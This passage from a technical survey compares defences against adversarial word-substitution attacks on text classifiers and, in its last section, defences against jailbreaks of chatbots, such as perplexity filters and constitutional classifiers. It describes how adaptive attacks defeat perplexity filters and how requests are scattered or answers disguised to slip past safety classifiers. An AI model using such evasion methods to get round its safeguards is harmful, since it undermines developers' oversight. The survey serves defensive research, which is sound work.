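The PGD search may miss the worst shift, so the loss it finds can be lower than the true maximum. Training against interval bounds uses an upper limit on the loss, which can be higher than the true maximum but never lower. Interval bounds can therefore support a proof of robustness, which PGD cannot.

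### Attack texts as training data

A simpler method is adversarial data augmentation. The defender runs an attack such as TextFooler on a trained model, adds the texts that fooled it to the training data with their correct labels, and trains again. For example, if changing "riveting" to "gripping" in a positive review fooled the model, the defender adds the altered review, labelled positive.

The adversarial texts used for retraining cover very little of what an attacker could do. Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, put the average number of synonym combinations for an IMDB review at 6¹⁰⁸, or about 10⁸⁴. The attack picks a few of them using its own synonyms and search rules, so the model learns to resist those choices. The texts also target the old model's weaknesses, and retraining may create new ones that they do not cover.

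Some protection carries over to other attacks, but the amount varies. In *Word Level Robustness Enhancement*, Huang, Yang and colleagues trained classifiers on adversarial examples and attacked them with TextFooler and SemPSO, which searches with a swarm of candidate texts. For a recurrent network on IMDB, TextFooler's success rate fell from 86% to 71%, but SemPSO's stayed above 99%. BERT did better, with TextFooler's success rate falling from 83% to 39% and SemPSO's from 93% to 58%.

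Training on random synonym swaps can make a model seem more robust than it is. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2020) trained BERT on sentence pairs in which words were replaced with randomly chosen synonyms, then averaged its predictions over several randomly altered copies of each input. Its accuracy was 72.7% under the PWWS attack but 27.0% under a genetic attack, which evolves a population of altered texts.

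Perturbing embeddings avoids outdated examples because training computes a new shift for every text at every update, using the model's current weights. It also needs no synonym list, but the shifted embeddings may not correspond to any real words.

### One FreeLB update

PGD training is wasteful. Each backward pass through the network can also produce gradients for the weights at almost no extra cost, but PGD training uses only those from the end of the search. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, use all of them. One update works as follows:

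1. Look up the embeddings of a small batch of training texts and add random noise, with a total length of at most ε.
2. Run the model on the shifted embeddings, compute the loss, and work backwards through the network. This gives one gradient for the weights and another for the shift.
3. Add the weight gradient to a running total, but leave the weights as they are.
4. Move the shift a distance α along its own gradient, and shorten it if it is now longer than ε.
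5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the model has run K times.
6. Divide the total by K and use this average to update the weights once.

If FreeLB perturbs an input in K = 3 steps and the gradients for one weight are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, it updates the weight using their average, 0.5. The model therefore learns from small perturbations as well as large ones. This is similar to training on a batch K times as large, hence the name, short for "free large-batch".

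An earlier method, FreeAT, updated the weights after every step. Each shift was then slightly out of date, because the search had computed it for the previous weights. FreeLB avoids this by keeping the weights fixed until the search ends.

Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, causes a similar problem. If different parts are off in each run, the search targets a slightly different network every time. Zhu's group therefore kept the same parts off for all K runs. On RTE, a small test of whether one sentence follows from another, this raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 87.1% to 88.1%.

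### Training on blends of synonyms

Dong and colleagues' method, ASCC, restricts the search to the convex hull of a word's synonyms, the smallest region without dents that contains all their embeddings. In the toy example with "riveting" at (3, 1), "gripping" at (2, 2) and "absorbing" at (3, 2), the hull is the triangle they form. It excludes the corner (2, 1), which matched no word but was inside the box and helped make the interval proof fail.

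Every point in the hull is a weighted average of the synonyms' embeddings,

w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_T v_T,

where the weights are at least 0 and add up to 1. ASCC produces the weights with a softmax, which guarantees both conditions. Gradient steps can therefore search for the blend with the highest loss without ever leaving the hull.

Most blends of synonym vectors still match no word, such as the point (2.67, 1.67) that equal weights give in the example. ASCC therefore subtracts a penalty proportional to the entropy of the weights, −Σ wⱼ ln wⱼ, from the quantity that the search maximises. Three equal weights have an entropy of 1.10, while weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.11, so the penalty steers the search towards points close to a single real synonym. With a convolutional network on IMDB, the penalty raised accuracy under the PWWS attack from 61.6% to 75.7%, and clean accuracy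 from 80.6% to 82.2%.

Each blend combines several embeddings, so training moves all of them together. The resulting embeddings are useful on their own. When Dong's group froze them and used them in an otherwise ordinary recurrent network, accuracy under the genetic attack was 73.4%, compared with 7.9% with standard embeddings.

Zhou and colleagues' Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble (DNE) starts from random blends of words, with weights drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random numbers that add up to 1. A small value of the distribution's parameter puts nearly all the weight on one word, so the blend resembles a real substitution, while a large value brings the blend close to the plain average. DNE then takes gradient steps towards blends with a higher loss and trains on every blend along the way.

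DNE also includes synonyms of synonyms, with less weight. At test time it averages predictions over random blends of the words it receives. If an attacker has changed "riveting" to "gripping", those blends may include "tight", which is not a synonym of "riveting". Training on the wider hull prepares the model for such blends. Without the wider hull, accuracy under the genetic attack on IMDB fell by 45 points, from 75.4%. Leaving out the gradient search lowered accuracy by 35 points, and leaving out the averaging lowered it by nine.

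### The 2021 benchmark

Earlier tests of these methods used different attacks with different limits. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li et al.) compared ten existing defences and one new one on BERT under the same rules. An attack could try at most 50 substitutes per word and change at most 30% of the words in a news item or 10% in a film review. The altered text had to score at least 0.84 for similarity to the original, and the number of queries could not exceed 50 times the number of words. Defenders did not know the attacker's synonym list.

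Li and colleagues also introduced FreeLB++, which removes the limit ε and takes more steps, up to 30 on AG News. Each step has a fixed length, so the number of steps controls how far the search can go. The original limit seems to have been far too tight. In a separate test on AG News, raising ε from 0.01 to 1 increased accuracy under the TextFooler attack from 21.8% to 45.2% for PGD and from 30.5% to 45.8% for FreeLB.

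| Defence | AG News, clean | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, BERT-Attack | IMDB, clean | IMDB, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 94.5% | 19.1% | 27.2% | 92.1% | 10.3% |
| added attack texts | 94.4% | 38.6% | 42.9% | 91.9% | 19.0% |
| PGD | 94.7% | 24.8% | 39.4% | 93.2% | 26.0% |
| FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | 43.9% | 93.0% | 29.4% |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 41.8% | 93.2% | 45.3% |
| DNE | 93.9% | 28.7% | 42.4% | 90.4% | 28.0% |
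| ASCC | 92.3% | 28.2% | 32.7% | 87.8% | 19.4% |
| SAFER | 94.3% | 31.8% | 39.3% | 91.5% | 39.5% |
| RanMASK | 91.7% | 37.9% | 49.5% | 92.3% | 22.0% |

On AG News, FreeLB++ raised clean accuracy by 0.6 points. Against TextFooler, it beat RanMASK, which Li and colleagues treated as the best earlier defence, by 13.6 points. Adding attack texts to the training data also did slightly better than RanMASK against TextFooler, but the defender has to know the attack beforehand. Against BERT-Attack, RanMASK beat FreeLB++ by almost eight points.

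The ranking also depends on how SAFER and RanMASK combine the model's outputs on random copies of the input. The table uses averaged scores. With majority voting, SAFER's accuracy under TextFooler on AG News rose to 78.6%, far above FreeLB++. Li and colleagues considered that comparison unfair because voting hides the small changes in confidence that TextFooler relies on.

ASCC and DNE did much worse here than in their original tests, largely because the attacker used a different synonym list from the defender. When both used the same list, accuracy under TextFooler on AG News rose from 28.2% to 39.0% for ASCC and from 28.7% to 44.9% for DNE. Convex-hull training bases its perturbations on real words, but only those on the defender's list.

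### Retests from 2022 to 2026

Other methods soon overtook FreeLB++. In *Weight Perturbation as Defense against Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2022) gave every adversarial training method ten steps and used limits like those of the 2021 benchmark. Under TextFooler on AG News, plain PGD reached 50.0% and FreeLB++ 47.6%. The paper's own method, MAWP, which also shifts the model's weights in a harmful direction during each update, reached 50.7% on AG News and 58.4% on IMDB, where FreeLB++ scored 48.2%.

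Wang and Lin (2025) reported less favourable results for embedding perturbation in their benchmark paper, *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*. They tested PGD, FreeLB and a variant called TAVAT, but not FreeLB++, on complete test sets with TextFooler's default settings. The table gives accuracy under attack on the short film reviews of SST-2, and training time relative to ordinary training.

| Defence | BERT | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | Training time, RoBERTa |
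|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 6.6% | 7.8% | 8.6% | 1 |
| PGD | 8.7% | 8.8% | 8.7% | 6.3 |
| FreeLB | 8.6% | 6.4% | 10.3% | 2.6 |
| TAVAT | 10.7% | 9.2% | 11.0% | 4.2 |
| temperature scaling | 41.6% | 45.6% | 55.0% | 1.1 |

Three of these defences use gradient searches, and none helped much. This agrees with Xu's results on SST-2, where FreeLB++ raised BERT's accuracy under an unrestricted TextFooler only from 11.8% to 13.3%. Short reviews and unrestricted attacks seem to be the hardest case for this kind of training.

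Temperature scaling divides the class scores by a constant, here 10, during training, and needs no search for perturbations. Its lead is large, but Wang and Lin tested it with TextFooler and TextBugger, which both rely on confidence scores. They note that badly calibrated confidence can make a model look robust by hiding the direction in which an attacker should search. They argue that temperature scaling corrects this problem, but an attack that needs only the predicted class would be a better check.

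The attacks are also old, because Wang and Lin used a toolkit that contains only attacks developed before 2021. Wang, Xiao and colleagues used the same toolkit to test PURE later in 2025 and acknowledged the same limitation.

In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (February 2026), Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin asked whether training against one kind of attack helps against others. They studied models that score texts instead of classifying them, including rerankers, which sort search results by relevance. Some attacks edited an irrelevant passage until it ranked first. Another inserted an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage and succeeded if the score rose.

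Protection against edits did not reliably extend to inserted text. For rerankers, sentence insertion succeeded 21.1% of the time without a defence, 20.1% after PGD training and 23.0% after training on simple character and word edits. Training on inserted sentences cut that rate to 0.2%, but HotFlip's success rate rose from 97.9% to 100%. Combining four training methods lowered both rates compared with no defence, to 0.3% for sentence insertion and 94.5% for HotFlip.

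The attacks in this study could try 256 candidates at each of up to 512 steps, which explains the high success rates. Training often made the attacks harder without stopping them. For rerankers, the combined method raised the average number of HotFlip edits from 62 to 151.

### Training time and new models

Each FreeLB update needs K forward and backward passes instead of one. In Wang and Lin's tests on three datasets, FreeLB took 2.2 to 3.1 times as long as ordinary training, and PGD took 4.1 to 10.2 times as long. The trained model then runs at normal speed, except with DNE, which in its main tests averages predictions over 16 blends of each text.

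The defender has to repeat the training for every new model and task, and may have to find new settings. *GenFighter* (Islam, Serra and Jajodia, 2024) retested FreeLB++ on two models. BERT's clean accuracy was 95.2% on AG News and 92.6% on SST-2, slightly higher than without the defence. RoBERTa's fell to 33.4% and 51.8%, not far above the 25% and 50% expected from random guessing. The training probably failed to converge. The FreeLB paper also reported that fine-tuning can be unstable, and that one of five runs failed with PGD on one task and with FreeAT on another.

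### Clean accuracy after retraining

Many researchers expect robustness to reduce clean accuracy, and there is good evidence for this. Zhu and colleagues cite losses from adversarial training of up to 10% on the image dataset CIFAR-10 and 15% on the larger ImageNet. Huang, Yang and colleagues found that training BERT on adversarial text lowered its clean accuracy from 93.7% to 91.0% on IMDB and from 86.8% to 82.5% on SNLI. ASCC raised BERT's accuracy under the genetic attack on IMDB from 16.4% to 70.2%, but it lowered clean accuracy much more, from 92.2% to 77.5%.

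Retraining on perturbed inputs does not always reduce clean accuracy. Zhu's group designed FreeLB to improve it, and the method raised BERT's overall score on GLUE, a set of nine language tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4. In tests by Li, Xu and Islam, FreeLB++ improved clean accuracy on AG News by 0.6 to 0.8 points. Tamber and colleagues also found that most of their training methods maintained or improved the quality of search results.

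The size of the perturbation probably explains much of the difference. Small shifts teach the model to ignore meaningless variation, while large ones can reach embeddings that belong to a different class. On SST-2, Xu and colleagues found that increasing the number of FreeLB++ steps from five to 15 lowered clean accuracy from 93.1% to 91.1% and raised accuracy under TextFooler from 27.5% to 36.2%. Some robustness therefore seems possible with no loss of clean accuracy, or even a small gain, but pushing the same method further does reduce clean accuracy.

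### When an attack fails

Adversarial training does not certify robustness. If TextFooler fails on a review, that shows only that one search, with one synonym list and a limited number of queries, found no version of the review that fools the model. Another attack may find one within the same perturbation set, and the test does not cover inputs outside that set.

Measured robustness depends heavily on the limits placed on the attack. When Xu and colleagues removed them, the accuracy of FreeLB++ under TextFooler fell from 47.6% to 28.2% on AG News and from 48.2% to 15.8% on IMDB. Some of the additional successful attacks may have changed the text's meaning, because the unrestricted attack can alter more words. But a limit on queries also stops searches that a patient attacker would continue, and Tamber and colleagues warn that small attack budgets make models look more robust than they are.

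A more thorough search gives stronger evidence, but not proof. Zhu's group started PGD from 100 random points around a text's embeddings and reached almost the same maximum loss each time. This suggests PGD finds the worst shift within that small region, but the embeddings of an attacker's synonyms may lie outside it. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues checked misspellings exhaustively and found many errors that HotFlip had missed, but most texts have too many possible versions to check them all.

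## Combined defences and their costs side by side

A detector leaves flagged texts unclassified, and a retrained model misclassifies some altered texts without flagging them. Several research groups have therefore combined parts of both approaches. The usual design flags a suspicious text, repairs it and classifies it again. Most clean texts aren't flagged, so the repair doesn't damage them.

### Four systems that detect and repair

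DISP, which Yichao Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2019, leaves the classifier unchanged and adds two language models. One estimates the probability that an attacker changed each token, and the other uses the context to restore the original word, so DISP is a detector followed by a filter. The extra models raise the number of parameters from 110 million to 330 million.

*Defending Pre-trained Language Models from Adversarial Word Substitution Without Performance Sacrifice* (Bao, Wang and Zhao, 2021) presents ADFAR, which needs no extra models. ADFAR gives BERT a second output layer that decides whether a text has been altered. Bao, Wang and Zhao run TextFooler on the training texts, add the results to the training set with their correct labels, and train BERT to classify and detect at the same time. If a text isn't flagged, ADFAR keeps BERT's first answer. If it is flagged, ADFAR replaces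 30% of the words, starting with rare ones, and runs BERT again. It picks each replacement at random from the word's close and common synonyms. The second output layer is a detector, the training on attack texts is a functional update, and the random synonym replacement is a filter. This filter resembles SAFER's random copies, but ADFAR makes only one copy, which isn't enough to give a certificate.

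TextShield, by Shen and colleagues, combines a detector with a filter. The detector uses gradients to measure, in four ways, how strongly each word influences the predicted class. It feeds the results to four small recurrent networks that jointly decide whether to flag the text. The filter then replaces the most influential words with their most frequent synonyms. Only these added parts need training.

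RAPID (Yang and Li, 2023, *The Best Defense is Attack*) trains one model to classify texts, detect altered ones and withstand the alterations. If the model flags a text, the method treats the predicted class as wrong and attacks the text with PWWS, which looks for synonym swaps that change the prediction. RAPID produces three such versions and returns the label of the one most similar to the other two.

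If the classifier has mislabelled a flagged text, as RAPID assumes, this repair can hardly fail when there are only two classes, because any change of label is a correction. Yang and Li report that it fixed 99.99% of correctly flagged attacks on Amazon reviews. But if the classifier was right, a successful counter-attack makes the answer wrong. The RedHerring attack triggers the detector while leaving the classifier's answer correct, so it could cause RAPID to replace correct answers with wrong ones. Yang and Li's test sets combine successful attacks with unaltered texts, so their results would not show this problem.

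### ADFAR, DISP and SAFER under TextFooler

Bao and colleagues compared these defences on BERT. The table gives accuracy on unaltered text, then accuracy under the TextFooler attack. MR contains short film reviews, and MNLI contains pairs of sentences.

| Defence | MR | IMDB | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 86.2% / 16.9% | 92.4% / 12.4% | 84.0% / 11.3% |
| adversarial training | 85.6% / 34.6% | 92.2% / 34.2% | 82.3% / 33.4% |
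| DISP | 82.0% / 42.2% | 91.7% / 82.0% | 76.3% / 35.1% |
| SAFER | 79.0% / 55.4% | 91.3% / 88.1% | 82.1% / 54.7% |
| ADFAR | 86.6% / 66.0% | 92.8% / 89.2% | 82.6% / 67.8% |

ADFAR had an advantage because it trained on TextFooler's output, but its robustness carried over to other attacks. On MR, its accuracy was 74.2% under PWWS and 70.4% under a genetic attack, compared with 34.2% and 21.3% for undefended BERT.

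The purpose of ADFAR's detector is to protect accuracy on clean text. Without it, ADFAR randomises every text and scores 85.0% on clean MR reviews and 72.8% under attack. Adding the detector raises clean accuracy to 86.6% but lowers accuracy under attack to 66.0%, because it misses some altered texts, which are then not randomised. It still raises many false alarms. In a test on 500 clean and 500 altered MR reviews, its precision and recall imply that it flagged about 9% of the clean ones.

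SAFER lost 7.2 points of clean accuracy on MR but only 1.1 on IMDB. IMDB reviews average 215 words and MR reviews 20, so if a random synonym spoils one opinion word in an IMDB review, others usually remain. Length can't be the whole explanation, because SAFER lost less than two points on SST-2 and MNLI, whose texts are no longer than those in MR. A classifier probably also needs many training examples to learn to cope with random synonyms, and MR has only 9,000, compared with 67,000 in SST-2 and 433,000 in MNLI.

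Zhao's group found much larger losses for SAFER, but with a synonym list that linked unrelated words and with settings that favoured robustness.

Bao and colleagues also timed the systems on the MR dataset. BERT alone took 15.7 milliseconds per text, ADFAR 18.1, SAFER 27.6 and DISP 38.9. SAFER's certificates rely on 5,000 copies of each text, which would take far longer to process than 27.6 milliseconds, so the comparison seems to use a lighter version of SAFER that doesn't produce certificates.

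### Getting past the detector

In 2022 Wang, Bao and colleagues extended ADFAR with a detector trained on four attacks, from misspellings to paraphrases. They also designed an adaptive attack on the random synonyms. It averages the classifier's scores over five randomised copies of each candidate text, which removes some of the noise that interferes with the search. The adaptive attack lowered accuracy by only 1.9 to 7.4 points across four datasets and two attacks.

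An attacker may do better by avoiding the randomisation, because a text that passes the detector goes straight to the classifier. The same group also ran TextFooler on plain BERT, allowing it only texts that their detector would not flag. The last column below converts the attack's success rates into accuracy.

| Dataset | Combined defence, TextFooler | Combined defence, averaging attack | Plain BERT, unflagged texts only |
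|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 66.2% | 60.1% | 51.9% |
| SST-2 | 72.3% | 65.8% | 59.4% |
| IMDB | 89.2% | 87.3% | 53.7% |
| MNLI | 68.1% | 63.4% | 45.9% |

The classifier inside the combined defence trains on randomised texts, so it may resist these attacks somewhat better than plain BERT. But a gap of 35 points on IMDB suggests that the headline figure depends on the attacker not knowing about the detector. Keeping the detector secret would not help much, because ADFAR randomises only flagged texts. An attacker who receives confidence scores could look for signs that a text was flagged by sending it twice and checking whether the scores change.

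### The same attacks for several families

Shen and colleagues compared TextShield with other types of defence on BERT. They added TextShield's corrector to two detectors, FGWS and WDR, so that these could also return an answer. On IMDB texts altered by TextFooler, accuracy was 79.0% for FGWS, 81.5% for WDR, 82.0% for ASCC, 85.5% for synonym encoding and 86.5% for TextShield. They left out interval bounds because these are too loose for BERT. Training a small convolutional network against such bounds gave 65.0% accuracy under attack and cut clean accuracy from 88.7% to 78.6%.

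These figures come from a fixed set of altered texts, which the attacks had not adjusted to each defence. *RMLM* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) ran new attacks on each defended model, with no limit on queries or changed words. Synonym encoding scored 19.6% there on IMDB under TextFooler, 66 points below its result in Shen's test.

RMLM, another combined defence, replaces about a quarter of the words, mostly with synonyms or mask tokens, and a second BERT then produces a cleaned-up text from the result. RMLM samples two such texts and flags the input if the classifier labels them differently, unless its predictions are too uncertain to be reliable. The table shows BERT's clean accuracy, then its accuracy under TextFooler and BERT-Attack. Flooding-X is a training method that stops the loss from falling below a set level.

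| Defence | IMDB | AG News |
|---|---|---|
| none | 92.6% / 1.8% / 0.7% | 94.4% / 39.0% / 38.8% |
| added attack texts | 92.7% / 21.0% / 16.6% | 94.4% / 55.2% / 46.4% |
| synonym encoding | 85.1% / 19.6% / 0.5% | 93.6% / 65.7% / 24.6% |
| FreeLB++ | 93.8% / 32.0% / 8.7% | 95.0% / 63.7% / 49.4% |
| Flooding-X | 92.5% / 34.6% / 28.4% | 93.6% / 46.6% / 35.2% |
| RanMASK | 93.0% / 51.6% / 24.7% | 92.8% / 59.7% / 44.0% |
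| RMLM | 92.3% / 54.7% / 32.5% | 94.1% / 81.0% / 48.1% |

RMLM leads in three of the four attack settings, and FreeLB++ leads in the fourth. On the short reviews of SST-2, RMLM raised accuracy under TextFooler from 21.8% to 52.6%, but it lowered clean accuracy by three points and barely helped against BERT-Attack.

Wang, Liu and colleagues also built an adaptive attack that inserts special tokens to mislead the second BERT. The attack lowered the accuracy of the RMLM variant that flags every disagreement from 50.4% under ordinary PWWS to 33.4% on IMDB, and from 76.3% to 46.4% on AG News. However, it altered 84% of the words on IMDB and 63% on AG News, so a reader would notice the changes in many of these texts.

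RAPID has not had a comparable test. Yang and Li collected texts that had already fooled its classifier and then ran the repair on them, so the attacker could not respond to the repair. On AG News, the repair raised accuracy against TextFooler from 50.5% to 92.1%, compared with 61.9% for adversarial training. RAPID did much worse against CLARE, an attack that uses a language model to choose its changes and was not in RAPID's training data. It detected only 63% of those attacks, and accuracy after repair was 65%.

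More recent comparisons are narrower. Wang and Lin tested seven existing methods in 2025, all of which change how the model trains. *AdaptDel*, also from 2025, does compare different families of defence. It ran the same five attacks on several smoothed classifiers and on FreeLB, using film reviews, news articles and emails. The smoothed classifiers were highly robust on the news and emails, while some word-substitution attacks succeeded against FreeLB.

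Diffusion-based defences for text, such as MaskPure, add noise or masks and then restore the text. Attacks on image defences work backwards through the whole restoration process, but the survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) found no published attack that did the same for text. MC²F, the embedding correction by Dang and Ma, is also a combined defence, and its tests had the same gap.

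### What each family costs

Wang, Xiao and colleagues observe that adversarial training mainly adds computation during training, while certified voting adds it during both training and use. The table lists the measurements for each family of defences.

| Family | Training | Model calls per input | Growth with text length and model size | Clean accuracy lost | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
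| Detectors | none, or a small model trained on attacks | about 3 for RTD-Guard, one per word for WDR | WDR's calls grow with length; every call costs more on a larger model | up to the false positive rate if the service rejects flagged texts | none |
| Bounds on every layer | 2 to 4 times as long with interval bounds | 1, plus the proof | looser with depth; no useful bounds yet for full-size BERT | 4 to 8 points in Jia's tests | proof for one text and a stated set of changes |
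| Smoothing | fine-tuning on altered copies | 1,000 to 30,050 | number of copies fixed; works at any depth | 0.3 to 12.3 points for AdaptDel | certificate with 95% to 99.9% confidence |
| Embedding updates | from fitting an add-on to retraining the classifier | usually 1 | little extra, except for TMD and MC²F | none to about 10 points on average | none, except with RobEn |
| Adversarial training | 2 to 10 times as long for FreeLB and PGD | 1 | no extra calls, but training repeats for each new model | from a small gain to 15 points | none |
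| Detection and repair (ADFAR) | generating attacks, then retraining | 1, or 2 if flagged | rarely more than 2 calls | from a gain of 0.4 to a loss of 1.4 points | none |

The losses of clean accuracy come from different datasets and models, so the ranges show what losses are possible but don't establish which family of defences is best. Model size also matters, because smoothing is the only one of these methods that yields certificates for word substitutions on full-size BERT, and it multiplies the computation of an already compute-intensive model by a thousand or more.

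### One million inputs a day

A service that classifies a million news items a day with BERT would need about an hour a day on one graphics card, at the classifier's speed in the RTD-Guard tests. The table scales this time by each defence's measured overhead. The overheads come from different machines and texts, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Defence | Equivalent model calls | Time on one card |
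|---|---|---|
| functional update with one run per text | 1 million | 1 hour |
| ADFAR | 1.15 million | 1.2 hours |
| TextShield | about 3.4 million | 3.4 hours |
| RTD-Guard | 4 million | 4 hours |
| WDR | 43 million | 44 hours |
| smoothing with 1,000 copies | 1 billion | 42 days |

Smoothing would need about 42 GPUs running around the clock to keep up with a day's traffic, or more than 200 with the 5,000 copies that SAFER uses. Interval bounds need much less compute where they work. At the speed Jia's group measured, a million certificates would take under an hour and a half, but that speed was for a small convolutional network rather than BERT.

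RAPID's running time depends on how many texts it flags. Yang and Li measured 0.008 seconds to classify a clean AG News item, about 1.3 seconds to repair a flagged one, and a false positive rate of about 2%. A million clean items would take 2.2 hours to classify, and repairing the 20,000 false alarms would take another 7.2 hours. Repairing an attacked text takes about as long as classifying 160 clean ones, so an attacker could slow the service by sending many altered texts.

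Running the vote only on flagged texts would save computation. If a detector flagged 10% of inputs, a billion calls would drop to about 100 million, plus the detector's own. But this gives up the guarantee, because an altered text that the detector misses goes to the ordinary classifier. The service could instead select texts by something the attacker can't control, such as the account type or the sum of money involved. The certificates would then remain valid for every text selected for the vote.

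### Access to the weights

A company that rents a model over the internet usually can't change the model's embeddings or weights, so its options are filters, smoothing, and detectors that need only the model's outputs, such as RTD-Guard.

Replacing some words at random before each query takes very little compute, and Wang, Liu and colleagues recommend it for models already in use. On IMDB, it raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 1.8% to 30.0% and lowered clean accuracy by less than a point. Under BERT-Attack, accuracy rose only from 0.7% to 6.2%.

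When the weights are accessible, a functional update is usually the natural starting point, because the compute used for training is spread over every later input. Wang, Liu and colleagues suggest that most services use only the jointly trained classifier from their RMLM system. It needs one run per text and scored 33.6% under TextFooler on IMDB, compared with 54.7% for the full system. ADFAR is a reasonable alternative if the service can tolerate an occasional second run.

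### How rare attacks are

A defence that lowers clean accuracy pays off only if attacks are common enough. Let L be the clean accuracy it loses, G the accuracy it gains under attack, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. It reduces the total number of errors when pG > (1 − p)L, or

p > L / (L + G).

On MR, SAFER loses 7.2 points of clean accuracy and gains 38.5 points under attack, so it would improve overall accuracy only if attacks made up more than 15.8% of inputs. On IMDB, it loses 1.1 points and gains 75.7, which lowers the threshold to 1.4%. In the RMLM comparison, FreeLB++ raised clean accuracy on both datasets, so it would help there at any attack rate.

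On MR, ADFAR's detector raises accuracy by 1.6 points on clean texts but lowers it by 6.8 points under attack. By the same calculation, it reduces errors as long as attacks make up less than 19% of inputs. A service under heavier attack would make fewer errors by randomising every input.

Rejecting flagged texts is also hard to justify when attacks are rare, because most alarms are then false.

### How much one error costs

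If one successful attack does as much harm as w ordinary errors, the condition becomes

p > L / (L + wG).

SAFER is worth using on MR once attacks exceed 0.19% of inputs if w = 100, compared with 15.8% if w = 1. A spam filter might have a w close to 1 if a successful attack only lets through an extra advertisement. A filter for malicious web requests could have a much higher w, because a single successful attack may let an intruder in.

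At very high values of w, an average over known attacks is weak evidence, because one unknown attack could cause most of the harm. A certificate is then worth the extra computation, especially when there are few inputs. A service that handles 1,000 critical documents a day could take a vote over 1,000 copies of each one. This would require a million calls a day, no more than the news service makes without any defence. The service could send documents that don't receive a certificate to a person.

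If an attacker can change any number of words and use synonyms the service cannot predict, none of these certificates applies. In that case, the service would have to combine a retrained model with human review of the most harmful decisions.

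## The three defences on large generative models

A large generative model, such as the one behind a chatbot, writes text instead of choosing a class. Developers train it to refuse harmful requests, and the typical attack is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets it to give a harmful answer anyway. Detectors, verification and functional updates all exist for these models, but they work under different conditions.

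A generative model has no single correct output to certify, since two good answers to the same question may have almost no sentences in common. Defenders therefore use a judge to sort answers into a few classes, usually harmful and harmless. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, count a defence as successful if the response contains a stock refusal phrase. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, check an answer against a list of relevant details and call it harmful if it includes at least half as many of them as an unprotected model's answer does. Success rates under the two rules aren't comparable.

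The attacker can also add any text, because a prompt to a chatbot, unlike an altered film review, doesn't have to keep its meaning for other human readers. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) therefore propose limiting how much computation the attacker can use instead of the number of changed words. Their tests allowed 513,000 model evaluations, while TextFooler averaged 166 queries per short film review.

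Large models also take far more computation to retrain. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, about 530 times as many as the larger version of BERT. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) write in *New Emerged Security and Privacy of Pre-trained Model* that retraining every layer is feasible for small models, but updating only some layers is more practical for large ones.

### Three baselines from 2023

Jain and colleagues compared detection, prompt rewriting and adversarial training as defences against one automated jailbreak, which appended a string of odd-looking tokens to a harmful request.

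Their detector was a perplexity filter. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. If pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to token i after reading the tokens before it, the log-perplexity of n tokens is

−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ.

Suppose a prompt has 50 ordinary tokens with a probability of 0.1 each, followed by ten added ones with a probability of 0.0001 each. The perplexity is 10 for the ordinary tokens, 10,000 for the added ones and 32 for the whole prompt. Checking perplexity in short windows therefore exposes a short attack that the overall average would hide.

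The table shows the results for Vicuna, a small open chatbot. Retokenization splits words into smaller pieces than usual, which breaks up the token combinations that the attack relies on.

| Defence | Attack success | Effect on ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| none | 79% | – |
| perplexity filter | 0% | flags 11% of prompts |
| perplexity filter with windows | 0% | flags 15% of prompts |
| paraphrasing by ChatGPT | 5% | answer quality falls by about 10% |
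| retokenization | 52% | share of answers preferred to a reference falls from 54% to 48% |

Paraphrasing brought the success rate of harmful requests on Vicuna back down to 5%, the same as without an attack. It did little for Alpaca, which complied with 95% of harmful requests even without an attack, because removing an attack doesn't make the underlying model more likely to refuse.

Adversarial training did not stop the attack. Finding one attack string can take hours on several graphics cards, so Jain's group instead mixed harmful prompts written by people into the training data, with refusals as the correct answers. Further training reduced the share of plain harmful requests that Alpaca answered from 95% to 89%, but the attack's success rate fell only from 96% to 95%. Alpaca's score for ordinary ability fell only from 48.5% to 47.4%. Training on harmful prompts alone soon produced a model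 that refused everything, and a method that also pushed the model away from harmful answers left it repeating the same token.

Jain and colleagues concluded that simple filters hold up better for language than for images, because their attack became almost ineffective when it also tried to keep perplexity low. Chen and colleagues later overturned this conclusion for attackers who know the defence, using a stronger search that optimises against the model and its filter together. In tests on 50 harmful prompts, the perplexity filter stopped none of these attacks on any of three models. With the same budget on Llama-3-8B, an attack that ignored the filter succeeded 8% of the time, compared with 88% for the full method, so the filter had seemed strong mainly because earlier attacks did not target it effectively.

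The recommendation to test defences against less informed attackers has held up better. When Chen's attacker had no access to the filter, between 70% and 100% of the attacks failed. But Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, point out that newer attacks produce natural-looking text, which gets past a perplexity filter even if the attacker doesn't know its settings.

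### Classifiers for prompts and answers

A trained safety classifier detects harmful content rather than odd wording. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first such system, which used one classifier for prompts and another for answers. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of 5,000 sampled conversations, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. According to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, participants in a public contest to break the system found one universal jailbreak, a strategy that works across many harmful questions.

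Because each classifier judged its text in isolation, attackers could scatter a request through a long prompt or have the model disguise its answer. Cunningham and colleagues' replacement judges the answer together with the prompt, in three steps:

1. A linear probe gives every token a score while the model writes. The score is a weighted sum of the model's own activations, and the probe averages it over recent tokens so that one odd value can't raise an alarm.
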